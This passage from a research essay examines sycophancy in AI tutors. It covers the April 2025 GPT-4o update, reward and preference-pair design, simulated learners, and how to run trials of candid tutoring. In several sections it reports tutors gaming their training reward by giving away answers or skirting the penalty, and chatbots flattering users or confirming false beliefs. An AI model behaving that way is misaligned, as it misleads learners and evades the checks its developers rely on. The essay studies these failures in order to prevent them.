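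The evidence on students is less direct. In the studies of AI writing feedback and chatbot practice described earlier, students' opinions of the help were more favorable than their measured improvement would suggest. But neither study compared a candid tutor with a flattering one, so they don't show that training on students' ratings would produce flattery.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated its general chatbot model, GPT-4o. The update flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because it changed several things at once, its account doesn't show how much of the problem came from the ratings.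 In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI also blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's checks had not stopped the release. The model did well on the company's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and went by the users' reaction. Developers are likely to repeat this mistake if they train a tutor to please learners and then judge it by whether learners are pleased. Ratings can still help to find problems. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and a teacher could read those conversations to find out whether the tutor made an error or the learner disliked a sound correction.

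### Written instructions

Developers can also instruct a model how to behave without training it further. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a survey of research on AI tutors, points out that a single instruction is now enough to build a fluent tutor. Detailed instructions can make a large difference to the strongest models. In *The Assistance Dilemma*, Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) tested several models on 100 simulated mathematics conversations, first with a plain instruction to tutor and then with one that included the scoring criteria. An AI judge scored the replies from 0 to 1.

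| Model | Demands rigorous reasoning: plain instruction | With criteria | Avoids helping too much: plain instruction | With criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.48 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.40 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.81 |

The second instruction described the judge's criteria, so the scores probably overstate how much better the models would teach. But the models could evidently do these things and mostly didn't until asked. The criteria did not cover flattery.

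Smaller models, which a school might run on its own computers, can misinterpret even a simple instruction. *Concept Tokens* reports a test of Llama 3.1 8B on 306 answers based on the writing of Uruguayan schoolchildren aged 9 to 11. The model had to recast answers that contained errors and ask a follow-up question. When told to use "recasting", it mostly corrected errors explicitly. Adding eight definitions of the term led it to recast errors, but it then also "corrected" nearly every right answer.

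The method that gives the paper its name is a compromise between these two. A language model represents each word, or piece of a word, as a list of numbers. The researchers added an invented word and adjusted only that word's numbers until the model could predict the text of the eight definitions, in which the invented word replaced "recasting". They then told the tutor to use the technique with that name. They gave the model no examples of learners or corrections.

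| Instruction | Errors recast | Errors corrected explicitly | Errors let pass | Right answers "corrected" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not mention correction | 23% | 24% | 53% | 8% |
| Names recasting | 17% | 78% | 5% | 70% |
| Names and defines recasting | 94% | 6% | Under 1% | 90% |
| Uses the invented word | 62% | 26% | 12% | 54% |

With the invented word, the tutor also asked a follow-up question 98% of the time, compared with 63% when it had the full definitions. Many of the needless corrections only restated a right answer ("She's fourteen years old"), as the Montreal teachers often did, but a child could still think the answer was wrong.

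The best choice depends on how often the learner makes errors. About 70% of the answers in this test contained errors. If we count both missed errors and needless corrections as failures, the tutor failed on 24% of answers with the invented word and 40% without any instruction to correct. For a stronger learner who makes errors in only 30% of answers, the invented word would make the tutor worse. At the same rates of missed errors and needless corrections, the tutor would fail on 41% of answers with the word and 21% without any instruction. These results come from one small model. Even if a tutor recasts reliably, learners may not notice the recasts.

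AI developers also publish general rules for their models, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. It explicitly discourages sycophancy, but OpenAI still released the April 2025 update because its tests did not check for it. OpenAI has since said that it is adding sycophancy tests to its release process, and that it will hold back a model over problems with honesty or personality even if users like it. For a tutor, a rule against flattery would also need more detail on which errors matter in a conversation about museums, for example, and when to let the learner try first.

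### Preference pairs that differ only in candour

Preference tuning can favour correction as easily as agreement if developers choose which reply wins. Suppose a learner writes, "Yesterday I go to the museum with my sister. Is that sentence OK?" A useful training pair would be:

| Preferred reply | Rejected reply |
|---|---|
| "That sounds like a fun day! Not quite: 'go' needs to be in the past tense. Can you fix it?" | "That sounds like a fun day! Yes, it is: 'go' is the right verb to use here. What did you see?" |

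The two replies have the same friendly opening and are about equally long. If the preferred replies in the training data were usually longer or colder, the model might learn to be long-winded or cold instead of candid.

The mathematics of a common method, direct preference optimisation, shows why a shared opening helps. Call the preferred reply *A* and the rejected one *B*. Let *p* be the probability that the model being trained gives to a reply, and *p*₀ the probability from the original model. Training increases

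[log *p*(*A*) − log *p*₀(*A*)] − [log *p*(*B*) − log *p*₀(*B*)].

The log-probability of a reply is the sum of the log-probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. Both replies open with "That sounds like a fun day!", which adds the same amount to both replies' log-probabilities and so cancels out. The training signal comes only from the words where the replies differ, starting with "Not quite" in one and "Yes" in the other.

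A model trained only on pairs like this could learn to answer "Not quite" to everything. The developers would also need pairs in which the learner wrote "went" and the preferred reply confirms it. They would need conversations in which the learner objects to a correction, too. The preferred reply would keep to the correction if the learner only cites a teacher, but accept the point if the learner gives a good reason. To teach restraint in praise, developers could pair two replies that make the same correction and prefer the one that doesn't also call the learner brilliant.

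Developers who write the pairs themselves also don't need raters to recognise when a tutor has politely given in. The AI judges used by Kasneci and Kasneci often disagreed about this. The rejected replies should therefore include subtle failures, such as "That works well in everyday speech", as well as obvious ones. A person who knows English has to check every pair, because an error in the preferred reply would teach the tutor to confidently make false corrections.

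### Rewarding what a simulated learner can do

Each pair covers one reply, but a hint may pay off only several turns later. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, rewarded whole conversations instead. Their tutor, a small model called Qwen2.5-7B, practised on 10,000 mathematics problems with a simulated learner, the same Llama model as in the recasting test. After each conversation, the simulated learner tried the problem several times. AI judges then checked whether the tutor had been helpful and had avoided giving away the answer. The reward was

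*r* = *s* − *λ* × (1 if any judge objected, otherwise 0),

where *s* is the share of attempts that were correct and *λ* is the size of the penalty. For each problem, the tutor held eight conversations, and training made it more likely to repeat whatever it had done in the better ones.

Suppose that telling the learner the answer always leads to success. With *λ* = 0.5, telling gives a reward of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so guiding the learner has a higher expected reward only if it works more than half the time. With *λ* = 1.5, telling gives a reward of −0.5 and is never worthwhile. The training results broadly match this reasoning.

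| Tutor | Rise in learner's success (percentage points) | Conversations that gave away the solution | Teaching score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen2.5-7B | 11.3 | 29.3% | −0.2 |
| Trained with *λ* = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% | −2.8 |
| Trained with *λ* = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% | 2.7 |
| Trained with *λ* = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% | 3.9 |
| Trained with *λ* = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% | 4.4 |
| Trained on preference pairs | 16.4 | 35.6% | 0.2 |
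| LearnLM 2.0 Flash | 4.3 | 0.9% | 6.8 |

The teaching score comes from a separate model that rates how well replies guide the student. Without a penalty, the tutor learned to give away the solution in nine out of ten conversations, because the simulated learner could still see the conversation when it was retested on the same problem. Tutors trained with a low penalty also got around the ban on giving away solutions, for example by leaving the learner only "2+3=?" to work out.

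The preference pairs hardly helped, but they were pairs of whole conversations that differed in many ways, so this result is weak evidence about the closely matched pairs described above. None of the training improved correction much. On a separate benchmark, the original model corrected students' mistakes accurately 4% of the time, and the versions trained with the reward did so 4% to 7% of the time. The reward increased when problems were solved and had no term for diagnosing errors.

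Google trained LearnLM, its family of models adapted for teaching, on a mix of synthetic and human-collected data. The 2025 version tested here had the best teaching score and almost never gave away a solution, but the simulated learner improved very little. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues suggest that LearnLM may hold back too much when a student needs direct help. That is possible, but their test also favoured tutors that told the learner more, so the small improvement doesn't show that LearnLM teaches badly. The comparison did not measure flattery.

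Macina and colleagues later changed the test. Their simulated learner tries a similar problem that it hasn't seen, with everything the tutor wrote hidden from it. Only the learner's own words remain. The reward depends on how much of the possible improvement the learner achieves:

gain = (success after − success before) / (1 − success before).

A learner that succeeds on 40% of attempts before the conversation and 70% afterwards has a gain of 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5. If the learner gets worse, the reward is the drop in its success rate.

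An AI judge also checks that the tutor doesn't hand over the solution and that everything it says is correct. A conversation that fails either check gets a fixed penalty, however much the learner gained. The correctness check fails any conversation in which the tutor makes a false correction or confirms a student's error, so it is close to the target of never confirming an error.

The checks were necessary. A small tutor trained without them gave away the solution in 61% of conversations, compared with 31% for one trained with them, yet the simulated learner's gain was almost the same (0.23 and 0.25). The learner did about as well when it copied an answer into its notes as when it worked the answer out. An AI judge also gave the tutor trained without the checks a lower score for factual correctness, 3.43 out of 5 against 4.19. Macina and colleagues removed both checks together and trained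 each version only once, so the effect of the correctness check alone is unknown. Their largest tutor scored slightly lower for correctness after training than before (4.56 against 4.77), which suggests the check does little for a model that is already accurate.

Training also changed how the largest tutor taught. The share of its moves that asked students to justify their answers rose from 9% to 22%, although the reward did not explicitly include justification. The tutor stopped setting independent work, because each conversation covered only one problem and the benefit of working alone would have come after it ended. Encouragement stayed at about 2% of moves. A tutor trained this way wouldn't flatter students, but nervous beginners might find it discouraging.

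Other researchers have changed the reward or the simulated student used in training. *PEARL* (2026) rewards emotional support as well as sound instruction and help with the learning process. In *StudentSim* (2026), people rated a chess tutor trained with a purpose-built simulated student higher than one trained with GPT-5.4 playing the student. The tutors were otherwise trained alike, so the choice of simulated student affects what a tutor learns.

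### Does warmth make a tutor less accurate?

Adding warmth to a reward may make a model less accurate and more sycophantic. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took replies from real chatbot conversations, rewrote them in a warmer style while trying to keep the content the same, and trained five models on the rewritten replies. They then asked the models questions about general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

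The warm models' error rates averaged 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals'. The gap was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and 11.9 when the user sounded sad. To check whether training itself caused the increase, Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on cold, direct versions of the same replies. Their error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below.

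An apologetic learner who is sure of a wrong answer meets both conditions that made the warm models worse. Ordinary tests might not reveal the problem, because the warm models did about as well as the originals on a standard set of mathematics questions. Developers would have to test their tutor with learners who sound upset and suggest wrong answers.

Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that models pick up the link from human writing, in which warm people often avoid contradicting others. If so, training could weaken it, for example with pairs of warm replies in which only the candid one is rewarded. They trained models for warmth alone, so their experiment doesn't test this. Instructing a model to be warm might also be safer than training it to be. An earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), found that instructions had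 smaller and less consistent effects, though errors still rose by up to 14 points when users stated false beliefs.

Other evidence suggests that developers can adjust praise and agreement separately. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025), Vennemeyer and colleagues examined the numbers that models compute as they process text. They found separate patterns for agreeing with false claims, agreeing with true ones, and praising too much. Strengthening or weakening one pattern changed the corresponding behaviour without affecting the others.

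A tutor could therefore praise less without becoming more argumentative. But developers who reduce excessive praise can't assume that the tutor has also stopped confirming errors, so they need to test for both. Vennemeyer and colleagues tested agreement more thoroughly than praise, and they adjusted the models' internal numbers directly. Ordinary training is less precise. When Ibrahim and colleagues tried to change only their models' style, the models' accuracy changed as well.

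### An example of a reward

Suppose developers want one score that covers both candour and learning. They could try

*R* = 4*S* − 2*C* − 2*F* − *E*.

*S* is the change in the learner's chance of getting a similar item right later without help. *C* is the number of errors the tutor confirms, including sound corrections it withdraws without good reason. *F* is the number of false corrections, and *E* is excess praise as Vennemeyer and colleagues measure it. The weights are invented, as are the values for these two replies to the museum sentence:

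| Reply | *S* | *C* | *F* | *E* | *R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Perfect! You're amazing at English. What did you see?" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | −2.8 |
| "Sounds fun! This was yesterday, so what should 'go' be?" | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |

The candid reply wins easily, but the same reward has odd effects elsewhere. A tutor that only asks "What did you see?" scores zero. Suppose the tutor isn't sure that a sentence is wrong, and let *q* be the probability that it is. Correcting earns 0.6 if the sentence is wrong and −2 if it is right, so correcting beats silence only when

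0.6*q* − 2(1 − *q*) > 0, or *q* > 0.77.

If false corrections had a weight of 0.5 instead of 2, the threshold would fall to about 0.45, and the tutor would correct some sentences that were more likely right than wrong. The weights determine how sure a tutor must be before it corrects a sentence. Confirming that a sentence is right earns nothing unless it helps the learner later, and loses 2 points if the tutor is mistaken, so a cautious tutor would stop telling learners when they were right.

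The tutor would probably learn other shortcuts. To avoid confirming errors, it could respond to everything with "Interesting, tell me more!", which learners may take as approval. It could also be vague enough about an error ("some people do say that") that the judge doesn't penalize it. To avoid false corrections, it could ask "Are you sure about the verb?" after every sentence. That asserts nothing, but it wastes the learner's time, and the question no longer signals a likely error.

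A tutor trained only to avoid excess praise might learn never to praise at all. Developers could add a small reward for saying specifically what a learner has done well, but the tutor might then find something to praise in every sentence. Developers would need to limit the reward to real improvements, such as the first correct use of a verb that the learner had previously got wrong.

Later success is the hardest term to fake, but a tutor can still teach to the test. If the test always uses "went", the tutor can drill "went" and ignore every other verb, so someone else should choose the test items. If a simulated learner's notes stay visible during the test, the tutor can dictate the rule and have the learner copy it out. Testing real learners some weeks later, without notes, would prevent this, but it would produce far fewer scores than training needs and would not show which of a hundred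 replies had helped.

Adding the terms together also lets the tutor trade one for another. With these weights, a rise of 0.5 in the learner's later success offsets one confirmed error. Developers who think a tutor should never call an incorrect sentence correct could use a pass-or-fail check instead, as Macina and colleagues did. But such a check needs a very accurate judge. If the judge wrongly flags 5% of sound replies, independently of one another, and a single flag fails the conversation, 43% of flawless conversations with 11 tutor replies would fail, and the tutor could improve its chances of passing by saying less.

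## How can we test whether a candid tutor teaches better?

A tutor can earn a high reward in training without teaching learners any more, so developers need tests that don't depend on the reward. Some of these tests take an afternoon and only check that the tutor behaves as intended. To find out whether learners benefit, researchers have to compare groups of real learners, which can take a school year.

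### Coding what the tutor says

The easiest test uses existing conversations. Lyster and Ranta sorted teachers' replies by hand, but a language model can now do much of this work. *SLA-LENS* gives GPT-4.1 each sentence of a lesson with the sentences around it, and GPT-4.1 picks labels from a fixed list. Nine labels cover feedback, including recasts, explicit correction and praise, and four cover the learner's reaction. A separate set marks the learner's errors. Developers could use these labels to count the errors a tutor left uncorrected.

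Three experts checked the labels for one Spanish lesson of 653 sentences, and GPT-4.1 matched those labels exactly on 77% of the sentences. Its F1 score, which combines the share of real cases it found with the share of its finds that were real, was 88% for feedback, 81% for learners' errors and 77% for reactions to feedback. But the 88% only measures how well GPT-4.1 recognised feedback of any kind. A test of candour depends on telling recasts from explicit corrections, which the F1 scores don't measure.

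Mistakes in labelling can also produce false differences between tutors. Suppose learners repair 40% of their errors with each of two tutors, one that recasts and one that corrects explicitly. If the program spots 90% of repairs after explicit correction but only 60% after recasts, it will report repair rates of 36% and 24%. Developers should therefore have a sample of each tutor's conversations labelled by people who don't know which tutor they are reading.

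A coding scheme may also have no category for undeserved praise. *The Missing Evaluation Axis* (2026) uses a rubric for a programming tutor that covers whether the tutor recognised a mistake, whether it revealed the answer, and whether its tone was encouraging, neutral or offensive. A tutor that called broken code brilliant would be coded as encouraging. To identify undeserved praise, coders must also judge the work being praised, as they do for Vennemeyer and colleagues' measure of excess praise.

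The same project compared two versions of the tutor, one of which checked for likely misconceptions from a list instructors had written. The versions ran in different semesters, so any difference in how students did could come from the students or the teaching rather than the tutor. Even perfect coding shows only how a tutor behaves and how learners react, and uptake is a poor guide to learning.

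### Changing one thing at a time

A tutor that praises more in ordinary conversations may have had better learners. Developers can avoid this problem by writing pairs of learner messages that differ in only one feature and comparing the tutor's replies.

| Learner's message | What a candid tutor should do |
|---|---|
| "Yesterday I go to the museum. Is that right?" | Correct the verb |
| "Yesterday I went to the museum. Is that right?" | Confirm the sentence |
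| After a correction: "My teacher says 'go' is fine there." | Keep to the correction |
| After a correction: "I'm telling it as a story, so can't I use the present?" | Accept the point |

Developers should score the "go" and "went" messages together. Suppose tutor A corrects "go" 95% of the time but also "corrects" "went" 40% of the time, while tutor B corrects "go" 85% of the time and "went" 5% of the time. Tutor A catches more errors, but tutor B is much better at distinguishing errors from correct forms, with a gap of 80 points between its two rates, compared with 55 for tutor A.

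Asking a tutor a neutral question helps to explain why it failed to correct a learner. Koyuturk and colleagues point to research in which models that could identify a correct answer in isolation failed to challenge a misconception in a realistic user's message. If a tutor can answer that "yesterday" calls for "went" when asked directly, but doesn't correct the learner's "go", its developers need to change how it responds to learners rather than teach it more grammar.

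Pairs also make small effects easier to detect, because each message is compared with its matched version. For example, a test might use 300 pairs in which the learner accepts a correction in one version and objects without a reason in the other. The tutor might abandon the correction only after the objection in 27 pairs, only after the acceptance in three, and make the same choice in both versions of the rest. If objections had no effect, a split at least as uneven as 27 to 3 would happen by chance less than once in 100,000 tests. Developers should run each pair several times, because models don't always give the same reply to the same message.

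The weak point is the scoring. It is easy to tell whether the tutor corrected the verb, but AI judges often disagree about whether a tactful reply has abandoned a correction. Developers also script the messages, and they may not think of everything that real learners say.

### Simulated learners

A simulated learner can hold thousands of long conversations overnight, which makes it useful for finding faults that build up slowly, such as a tutor praising more with every message. Using a simulated learner to decide which tutor is better is much riskier, because it may not react as real learners do.

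In *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) tested whether six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, could predict how 321 Japanese high school students rated AI-written feedback. The students had answered multiple-choice biology questions, received the feedback, and rated it on six criteria, such as how easy it was to understand. The feedback came in six styles, including one that gave plain hints, one that covered everything needed to reach the answer, and one that used praise and encouragement.

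For individual students, the correlation between predicted and real ratings was only about 0.1 for many of the models, which is close to guessing. It rose to 0.48 at best when a model also saw six of the student's other ratings. Predicting group averages was easier. GPT-5's ranking of the styles and criteria correlated at 0.64 with the students' ranking, but that of the smallest model, Qwen3-VL-8B, correlated at only 0.06. Describing the students' personalities to the models raised this correlation from 0.43 to 0.71 for Gemini 3.5 Flash but lowered it from 0.53 to 0.10 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

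The models also erred mostly by rating feedback too highly. Their average ratings differed from the students' by at least one point on a three-point scale in 387 cases, and were higher in 372 of them. Of these, 153 involved feedback that covered everything, 62 encouraging feedback and 48 plain hints. Developers who chose a tutor by simulated ratings would therefore probably end up with one that explained too much. The bias towards praise was weaker, but it would still skew a test of candour against the candid tutor.

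These results come from one subject and from students at an academically selective school. They also concern opinions, so even a model that predicted every rating perfectly would show only which tutor learners like, and learners often like feedback that doesn't help them much. A simulated beginner doesn't have to learn anything. The model playing the part can already give "went" as the past of "go", will still be able to in three weeks, and can't get discouraged and delete the app. Developers can use simulated learners to reject a tutor that confirms errors or gives away answers, but not to show that a candid tutor teaches better.

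### A small experiment with students

*Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) reports one of the few experiments that varied how much a chatbot agreed with real students. The 24 participants used two chatbots to find faults in machine-learning models. One chatbot was highly sycophantic, and the other corrected misconceptions more often. Students improved their understanding less with the sycophantic chatbot, especially when they started with a mistaken belief. They relied on both chatbots about equally, but they more often followed irrelevant or incorrect advice from the sycophantic one.

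This is more direct evidence for candour than anything from classroom research, because the researchers changed how much the chatbot agreed with students. But 24 students is a very small group, and the experiment can't show whether the difference lasted. *Invisible Saboteurs* calls for research that follows learners over time. Agreement also differs from praise, so the result doesn't show whether the more corrective chatbot could have praised students lavishly without doing harm.

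### Recent trials of AI tutors

Larger studies have followed pupils for months, but some cannot separate the tutor's effect from the pupils' own motivation. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes the introduction of Goblins, a mathematics tutor, to 6,000 pupils in Arizona. Pupils who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher at the end of the year than similar pupils who used it less, but they may have been keener on mathematics already. A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning the tutor to pupils at random.

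*Teaching with Gemini* (Google and Fab AI, 2026) reports a trial in Sierra Leone in which some classes used Gemini's Guided Learning feature in half of their mathematics lessons and the others had ordinary lessons. Oreopoulos and Low tested Khanmigo, the AI tutor on the practice website Khan Academy, in remedial mathematics sessions in Tennessee (*One Click Away*, 2026). *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, October 2026) reports a trial at the University of Maryland in which some instructors' classes got access to a study assistant that used GPT-4o and the course materials.

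| Trial | Participants | Assigned by chance | Length | Effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Fab AI | 1,763 students aged 13 or older | 48 classes | Eight weeks | +0.26 on a mathematics test |
| Oreopoulos and Low | Pupils in 18 middle schools | 53 year groups | Two school years | +0.06 to +0.08 a year in mathematics |
| Liu and colleagues | 2,379 undergraduates | 30 instructors | One semester | −0.37 on final grades within the same course |

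The gain in Sierra Leone would move an average student from the 50th to the 60th percentile. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true effect could be close to zero or very large. Students who were already strong in mathematics gained more. Teachers planned each lesson, had students work in pairs with Gemini, and then led a class discussion. The ordinary lessons differed from these in more than the lack of AI, so the gain can't be attributed to Gemini alone.

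Khanmigo's effect in Tennessee was about what earlier research would predict from Khan Academy without an AI tutor. A candid reply can't help a pupil who never opens the chat, and although almost every pupil tried Khanmigo, the median pupil sent it a message in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were one- or two-word answers or clicks on suggested messages.

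In the Maryland study, grades fell by 0.29 standard deviations across all courses among students with access to the tutor, though the fall was not significant at the usual 5% level. These students also took part less in online course activities, by 0.90 standard deviations within the same course. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, argues that it is implausible that access to the tutor caused such large effects, because only about 15% of the students with access ever used it, and around 40% of those had a single session.

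A rough calculation supports this objection. If the whole fall of 0.37 came from the 15% who used the assistant, their grades must have dropped by

0.37 / 0.15 ≈ 2.5 standard deviations.

That would take an average student to the bottom 1% of the class, often after one conversation. The assistant might have affected students who never used it, for example if instructors changed how they taught. Liu and colleagues also say the result has to be interpreted in light of the other AI tools available to students. Instructors differ in how they teach and mark, and with only 30 of them, a few could shift the averages considerably. Palmer (2026), in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*, quotes the university's provost as saying the study has no "clear findings". The university has delayed making the assistant more widely available.

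None of these three trials varied how the tutor praised or corrected students, so they can't show whether candour helps. In Sierra Leone, Gemini asked guiding questions in 76% of its messages and gave direct solutions in only 2%, but every class with Gemini used the same feature. The Maryland instructors chose for themselves whether to switch the assistant from giving answers to guiding students towards them, and only two ended the semester with the guiding mode on. Only 0.7% of students' requests were for feedback on their own work, so the assistant had few occasions to be candid or flattering.

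Google and Fab AI plan to link particular tutoring moves to learning in later trials. That will be informative, but unless they assign the moves at random, the results will have the same weakness as the classroom recordings, because a tutor chooses its moves in response to the student.

Two other trials came closer. Oreopoulos and Low describe an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse on a later exam taken without it. A version restricted to guidance avoided the harm. This suggests that how much of the answer a tutor gives away can matter, but it is little evidence about the effects of praise or of how openly a tutor points out mistakes.

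In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), Google and the education company Eedi compared the AI tutor LearnLM with human tutors in British mathematics lessons. Students were 5.5 percentage points more likely to succeed on a new topic after a session with LearnLM than after one with a human tutor. The interval runs from −1.4 to +12.4, so there may have been no difference. Human tutors checked LearnLM's messages before students saw them, and often had to step in because it kept asking questions after the student had lost patience. A trial of self-correction prompts should therefore fix in advance how many times the tutor asks before it gives the answer.

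### The missing trial

To test candour, researchers should give every learner the same model and change only how it corrects and praises. The Hechinger Report describes a trial in Taiwan with a similar design. All students learned programming with the same AI tutor, but some worked through problems in an order the system chose for them and others in a fixed order from easy to hard. Any difference between the groups therefore came from the order.

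A trial with adult learners of English could use four versions of the tutor, by crossing two forms of correction with two levels of praise:

| | Praise only when earned | Generous praise |
|---|---|---|
| **Explicit correction** | "I like museums too. It's 'went', not 'go'. What did you see?" | "You're doing brilliantly! It's 'went', not 'go'. What did you see?" |
| **Recast** | "I like museums too. So you went with your sister. What did you see?" | "You're doing brilliantly! So you went with your sister. What did you see?" |

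All four replies give the right form, are about equally long and end with the same question. The explicit corrections differ from the recasts only in telling the learner openly about the mistake. A self-correction prompt would also withhold the answer and give the learner an extra attempt, so Goo and Mackey's objection that researchers were comparing several things at once would apply again. The prompt could be added as a third form of correction, with 50% more learners.

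The tutors that praise only when it is earned should still mention real improvements. The tutor doesn't tell the learner that "go" was right in any of the four replies. The trial therefore wouldn't measure the harm of confirming errors, but it also wouldn't require anyone to mislead learners about a particular sentence.

A separate program should decide which errors to correct before the tutor writes its reply. Otherwise the explicit tutor might correct more often, and researchers couldn't tell whether openness or frequency made the difference. The developers should keep the same version of the model throughout. Gemini 3.0 Pro replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks before the end of the Sierra Leone study. That didn't harm a comparison between AI and ordinary lessons, but a new model might praise more or follow its instructions less closely, which could affect a comparison between tutors. Researchers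 should code a sample of conversations to check that the four tutors differed as planned.

Suppose the learners take a test and then have three 15-minute conversations a week for eight weeks, six hours in all. They take another test at the end and a delayed post-test six weeks later, without AI. The tests should include verbs that did not come up in the conversations and a task in which learners speak freely. The markers shouldn't know which tutor each learner had.

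The delay before testing matters for AI tutors as much as for teachers. Oreopoulos and Low also ran an experiment in a single class. Access to an AI tutor helped pupils get the next question right, but the effect on a short test a week later was small and too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

This design covers only language learning. A trial in mathematics would need its own forms of correction and its own test, and the result in one subject may not hold in the other.

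### Confidence, persistence and dropout

Flattery could leave learners with the same knowledge but a worse idea of how much they know. To measure this, researchers can ask learners how sure they are of each test answer, from 0 to 100%. A learner who is 80% sure on average but gets 60% right is overconfident by 20 points. Harsh correction might instead make learners underconfident, so that they are, for example, 50% sure on average but get 70% right.

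*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) offers a model for this kind of measurement. The researchers asked 557 adults to discover a rule while receiving feedback that confirmed their ideas, feedback that contradicted them, or responses from an ordinary GPT chatbot. They recorded both whether people found the rule and how their confidence changed, so they could check whether people who never found it became more confident anyway.

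Researchers should measure persistence separately. After the eight weeks, learners could keep the tutor for another three months, and researchers could record how long they used it and whether they chose harder topics. They should also record who stops early, and when.

Dropout can make a tutor look better than it is. Suppose 100 learners get each tutor, of whom 50 will score 50 on the final test and 50 will score 70, whichever tutor they have. The true averages are both 60. If 30 of the weaker learners quit the candid tutor and nobody quits the other, the average among those who finish with the candid tutor is

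(20 × 50 + 50 × 70) / 70 ≈ 64.

The candid tutor seems to have added four points, but it only drove away weaker learners. Researchers should therefore try to test everyone who started, including those who quit, and compare learners by the group they were randomly assigned to.

### How many learners?

Suppose each group has *n* learners and we measure scores in standard deviations. The difference between two group averages then varies by chance with a standard deviation of √(2/*n*). For an 80% chance of detecting a true effect *d* at the usual 5% significance level, *d* has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 times as large as that. Solving for *n* gives

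*n* = 2 × 2.80² / *d*² = 15.7 / *d*².

Halving the effect therefore quadruples the number of learners needed:

| True effect (*d*) | Learners per group | Total for two groups | Total if 19% miss the final test | Total if whole classes get the same tutor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 175 | 350 | About 430 | About 1,600 |
| 0.2 | 393 | 786 | About 970 | About 3,600 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 3,140 | About 3,900 | About 14,400 |

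Researchers can test correction and praise in the same experiment without doubling these totals. With 350 learners, they can compare the 175 who received explicit correction with the 175 who received recasts, then regroup the same 350 to compare kinds of praise. Testing whether generous praise weakens explicit correction in particular would require a larger study. Detecting a difference of 0.3 between the effects of correction with and without generous praise would take four times as many learners, or about 1,400.

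The 19% dropout figure comes from a trial in Sierra Leone that enrolled 1,763 students. Its record in the AEA RCT Registry lists only 1,423 in the balanced panel, which normally means those who took both tests. An app that people use by choice could lose a far larger share.

The last column accounts for classmates sharing a teacher and tending to score alike. If classes have 25 learners and 15% of the variation in scores is between classes, as assumed here, a study needs 1 + 24 × 0.15 = 4.6 times as many learners (before any dropout). The interval in Sierra Leone was about as wide as expected from roughly 300 students assigned individually. Researchers who compare versions of an AI tutor can largely avoid this increase, because software can give each learner in a class a different version. Classmates can't easily receive each other's corrections, though they may compare notes.

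Planning for an effect of 0.3 would be optimistic. That is close to the gap between explicit correction and recasts in Lyster and Saito's review, but most of the explicit corrections there came from elaborate classroom routines. In Tennessee, the whole programme added less than 0.1 a year, and a change in wording seems unlikely to add more. A trial with about 4,000 learners would be large for language research but small for a company whose app has millions of users.

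Learners also have to use the tutor. If a candid tutor raised users' scores by 0.3 but only 15% of learners in each group used it, as in Maryland, the average difference would shrink to 0.045, and detecting it would take about 7,750 learners per group. The conversations should therefore be part of a course, and the tutor should respond to every error it is meant to correct without waiting for the learner to ask.

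### Which results would count against candour?

Researchers should decide which results would count against candid tutoring before they see the data, because almost any result can be explained away afterwards. The clearest evidence against explicit correction would be if learners who received recasts scored higher on average on the delayed post-test. Higher scores among learners who received generous praise would count against praising only when it is earned. The two results could differ, and developers might then keep explicit correction but praise more generously, or use recasts but praise only when it is earned.

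Equal scores would also weaken the case for candour if the trial was large enough. With 175 learners per group, the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.21 either side of the estimate, so an estimate of zero would still be compatible with a useful benefit or a worrying harm. With 1,570 per group, it extends only 0.07. If the larger trial produced an estimate of zero, developers who wanted a candid tutor would have to defend it on the grounds that it was honest or that its learners judged their own ability more accurately.

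A candid tutor could also produce better test results but less learning overall, if its learners practise less. If it teaches 25% more per hour but its learners practise for 20% less time, they learn the same amount in total as they would with the gentler tutor (1.25 × 0.8 = 1). With any larger loss of practice, they would learn less. The three months of voluntary use would give a first estimate of any loss of practice, though a company could follow learners for longer.

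Low ratings alone shouldn't count against candour, nor should fewer repairs during the conversations, since neither reliably measures learning. But developers should take it seriously if anxious learners do worse with the candid tutor while others do better, as DeKeyser's results suggest they might. Researchers would need to measure anxiety at the start and recruit enough anxious learners to compare the tutors within that group. If only a quarter of the learners are anxious, the trial would need four times as many people to measure the effect on them as precisely as the average effect, so a trial just large enough to find an average benefit could easily miss harm to the anxious learners.
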